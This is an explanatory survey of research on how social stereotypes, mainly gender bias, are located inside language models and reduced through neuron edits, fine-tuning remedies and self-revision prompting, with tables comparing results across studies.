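A neuron in a language model is a single number that a layer computes for each token. Researchers measure how much one neuron contributes to a stereotype by copying its value from one sentence into another and seeing how the prediction changes. This is a form of causal mediation analysis.

In an invented example, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 40% of the time and "he" 10% of the time, so the ratio of "he" to "she" is 0.25. The researcher then runs the model on "The man said that", records one neuron's value and copies it into the sentence about the nurse. If "he" rises to 12% and "she" falls to 36%, the new ratio is 0.33, and the neuron's effect is

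0.33 / 0.25 − 1 ≈ 0.33

If the ratio stays at 0.25, the neuron has no effect on this choice by itself.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought this method to language models in 2020. According to *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), they found that gender bias in GPT-2 was concentrated in about 4% of its neurons.

Later studies point to different parts of the model. Each layer has an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. *BiasEdit* (2025) traced gender bias in a medium-sized GPT-2 using StereoSet, a collection of stereotyped sentences and alternatives to them. In the first six layers, the feed-forward parts mattered much more than attention, peaking at layer 5 (counting from 0). *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared attention for matching and mismatched pairs of pronouns and occupations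 and found by far the largest differences in layers 0 and 8, though large differences do not prove that those layers cause the bias.

In *I Can Debias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that help it avoid stereotypes. They used BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. In one, Daniel and Susan both get difficult math questions in a job interview, and the model has to answer who is good at math. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. On questions like this, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was right 66.6% of the time. After the researchers switched off the neurons they had identified, which made up less than 2% of the parameters, it was right 2.3% of the time. Switching off randomly chosen neurons in the same layers lowered accuracy only to 59.9%.

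Zhang and colleagues found the neurons mostly in the attention parts of later layers, but they searched only the attention parts, so they could not have found any in the feed-forward parts. The accuracy score also counts only whether the model answers that there isn't enough information. The neurons may therefore help the model detect any question that lacks information, whether or not it concerns a stereotype.

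These studies disagree partly because they tested different models and measured different things. Results from small models also may not apply to larger ones. *UGID* (Ding, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that correcting attention alone reduced bias considerably in GPT-2 but had much less effect in models with billions of parameters. The studies do agree that much of the processing behind stereotypes takes place after the input table, some of it in the first layers.

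### Bias that returns with further training

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques for Pre-trained Language Models* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2022) compared five methods for reducing social bias in BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Two used projection, which removes gender directions from a model's vectors. The most effective was Self-Debias, which lowers the probability of biased words as the model writes, without changing its vectors. Improving bias scores often made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and the five methods worked less consistently for race and religion than for gender.

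Developers who download an edited model will usually fine-tune it for a particular task. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues tested whether the edit still helps after fine-tuning. They reduced bias in RoBERTa before fine-tuning it to predict occupations from biographies or detect toxic comments. Reducing bias beforehand did little to make the finished classifiers fairer, and bias in the fine-tuning data explained their unequal treatment of different groups better than bias in the original model did.

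Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, studied debiasing during fine-tuning. They trained RoBERTa on the same biographies, after either deleting names and gendered words or balancing the number of women and men in each occupation. To balance the numbers, they either repeated biographies of the smaller group (oversampling) or dropped some from the larger one (subsampling). They then froze the language model and retrained only the last layer, which chooses the occupation, on the original biographies.

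The first two columns of numbers show how closely the gap in true positive rates between women and men follows the share of women in an occupation, with 0 meaning no such pattern. The last column shows how easily a second classifier can learn gender from the model's vectors, with higher numbers meaning it is easier.

| Training data | Pattern after fine-tuning | Pattern after retraining the last layer | Gender in the vectors |
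|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 0.78 | 4.12 |
| Gendered words deleted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.70 |
| Oversampled | 0.73 | 0.81 | 8.52 |
| Subsampled | 0.32 | 0.70 | 3.57 |

When Orgad and colleagues retrained the last layer after subsampling, which had seemed by far the best remedy, most of the bias came back. The language model had kept nearly as much information about gender as without any remedy, and mainly the last layer had learned not to use it. A further experiment confirmed that the last layer can learn this on its own. When they trained one on subsampled data and left RoBERTa, and therefore its vectors, unchanged, the pattern fell to 0.15.

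Some remedies lasted better. For coreference, adding copies of the training sentences with the genders swapped cut the gap between stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences from 6.6 points to 2.3, and retraining the last layer on the original data raised it only to 3.7. When names were also replaced with neutral labels, retraining raised the gap from 2.4 to 2.9. Swapping had made gender harder to recover from the vectors, so the new layer had less gender information to use.

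The models in these three studies have at most a few hundred million parameters, and people seldom used them for conversation. Modern chatbots usually answer without a separate classification layer, so developers are less likely to retrain them. But many developers still fine-tune them on their own data, which could bring bias back in the same way.

### Neurons just before the prediction

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, edit the model near its output instead of at its input embeddings. They argue that a single neuron in an early layer has little influence on the output, because later layers transform its value and may suppress it. They therefore change the last hidden state, h, from which the model computes each token's score.

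The difference between the scores of "she" and "he" is a sum over the coordinates of h:

score(she) − score(he) = Σⱼ dⱼ hⱼ

where dⱼ is the difference between the two words' output vectors at coordinate j. In an invented example with two coordinates, d is (1, 0.5), and h is (2, 1) after a sentence about a nurse and (−2, 1) after one about a surgeon. The sums are 2.5 and −1.5, so "she" gets 92% of the probability in the first sentence and 18% in the second, counting only these two pronouns. Setting the first coordinate to 0 in every sentence makes both sums 0.5, and "she" gets 62% in both. The occupation then no longer matters, although the model still slightly prefers "she". The edit would also remove gender information that the model needs, such as a "Mr." earlier in the sentence, if it is stored in the same coordinate.

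To choose coordinates, Lin and colleagues first look for words from which the model predicts a person's group, such as "gentle" or "cheerleader" for gender. They then raise each coordinate gradually from zero to its normal value and add up its effect on the bias. One version measures how the model predicts a group from such words, and the other measures how it predicts the words from a group.

With the second version, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters chose the stereotyped pronoun in 50.5% of the sentences in WinoBias, a coreference test, down from 62.6%. Its accuracy rose from 54.5% to 74.5% on ambiguous BBQ questions but fell from 91.2% to 89.0% on those with a clear answer. The improvement was smaller on StereoSet, where the model preferred the stereotyped option for gender over the unstereotyped one 69.8% of the time, down from 77.3%.

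An edit can also produce a good bias score by damaging the model. An older neuron method called IG² reduced the smaller Llama 3.2's preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet from 82.4% to 44.7%, the closest result to the ideal of 50%. But the edited model chose a nonsensical option about a third of the time, which the original model hardly ever did. Lin and colleagues point out that a model that answered at random would have almost no measurable bias.

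### Strengthening neurons instead of suppressing them

*Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (Pan, Raj and colleagues, 2026) introduces KnowBias, a method that tries to make better use of a model's ability to recognize bias. KnowBias prompts the model with simple questions such as "Do you think that race influences problem-solving skills?", where the expected answer is "no", and identifies the feed-forward neurons that contribute most to the expected answers. It then multiplies those neurons' values whenever the model runs. The method needs as few as 45 questions and no retraining.

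The method helped with gender on most tests, but not in every model:

| Model | CrowS-Pairs, before | After | StereoSet, before | After | Science questions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 51.0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 77.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 57.8% | 54.9% |

CrowS-Pairs measures whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to matched alternatives, and a score of 0.5 is ideal. The StereoSet score combines fairness with sensible language, and 1 is ideal. The science questions come from OpenBookQA, on which two of the three models lost about three to four points, so the method somewhat reduces ability.

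KnowBias had the best average rank among eight methods, but ranks don't measure the size of an improvement. On ambiguous BBQ questions about gender, for example, the unedited models already had bias scores between −0.03 and −0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, so they had little bias to remove.

The neurons affected more than one kind of bias. Editing those that Pan and colleagues found with questions about gender also raised Llama 3.2's StereoSet score for race from 0.75 to 0.78. It would be hard to get this result by removing a gender direction from the vectors, because that direction contains little information about race.

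### Keeping bias from moving between parts

Ding and colleagues worry that if a developer corrects only one part of a model, another part will compensate for the change. Their method, UGID, runs the model on pairs of sentences that differ only in a word such as "he" or "she". It trains selected middle layers to produce similar attention and hidden states for both sentences. Another term in the training objective balances the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the output. Separate training pairs such as "king" and "queen" are meant to keep words that are gendered by definition distinct.

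The training set has only 10 pairs of occupations and 6 pairs of words gendered by definition. An experiment on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 removed parts of the method to measure what each contributed. A bias ratio of 1 means no preference for either gender.

| Version | Bias ratio | Difference in attention | Difference in hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.14 | 0.211 | 5.20 |
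| Without the attention, hidden-state and output terms | 4.56 | 0.217 | 5.26 |
| Without the attention and hidden-state terms | 1.03 | 0.207 | 5.22 |
| Full method | 0.94 | 0.007 | 0.06 |

Balancing the output alone brought the ratio close to 1, although the model processed the two sentences about as differently as before. The full method made the processing nearly identical, as intended, but brought the ratio no closer to 1 than balancing the output alone did. The constraints on attention and hidden states might still help with new kinds of sentences or after further training, which this comparison did not cover.

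The full method worked on differently worded prompts, where it reduced the ratio from 9.00 to 1.06. Ordinary training on gender-swapped text gave a ratio of 1.16. The full method hardly changed how well the model predicted text. But accuracy on BBQ's gender questions rose only from 38.8% to 39.8%, and guessing among the three answers would give 33%. When Ding and colleagues applied the method to regional stereotypes, accuracy on distinctions the model should keep fell from 100% to 50%.

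### Asking the model to revise its answer

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. One is to recognize a stereotype, reflect on why it may be wrong and replace it with a fairer statement. For example, "Women are too emotional to be good leaders" is replaced with a statement that leadership depends on skills, experience and judgment. Models can follow these steps in a second pass over their own answers, learn them from 500 training examples, or do both.

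The researchers tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 27 billion. Revision alone and revision combined with training had the two best average ranks on every model, ahead of eleven earlier methods, including the one by Lin and colleagues. In the best result, the average distance from an unbiased score was 2%, and the model answered 90% of the reasoning questions correctly. Training on gender also reduced other kinds of bias, by up to 14.8%.

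Training without revision reduced bias only slightly and inconsistently. On the two larger models, revision alone worked best, and it changes none of the model's parameters. However, revision requires the model to write each answer twice, so users pay for more tokens and wait longer.

Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a model now processes social information differently or has just become better at giving answers that score well. The second explanation is plausible, since balancing the output in UGID improved the score without changing the model's internal processing. The difference may not matter to someone using a chatbot as long as the answers stay fair, but it matters more if a developer later fine-tunes the model or uses its hidden states for search.

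### Missing comparisons

None of these four papers compared its method with an edit to the input embedding layer, or with LEACE or another form of linear erasure, so their experiments can't show how much of the improvement a developer could get from the simpler edit. A developer could test this with little effort by running WinoBias on a current model before and after removing gender from its input embedding layer.

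The tests are also narrow. The main ones are all in English, and most have the model choose between a few prepared answers or sentences. Raj and colleagues added open-ended text but not conversations. Stereotype scores don't measure whether a model understands African American English as well as Standard American English, even though Yang found that models' hidden states differ between the two. Making "he" and "she" equally probable also doesn't help people who use "xe".

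The main experiments tested the edited models without further training, so they could have missed a weakness like the one Orgad and colleagues found in subsampling. Researchers could run a similar test on the newer methods by fine-tuning each edited model on ordinary data, such as a company's past hiring decisions, and then measuring its bias again.
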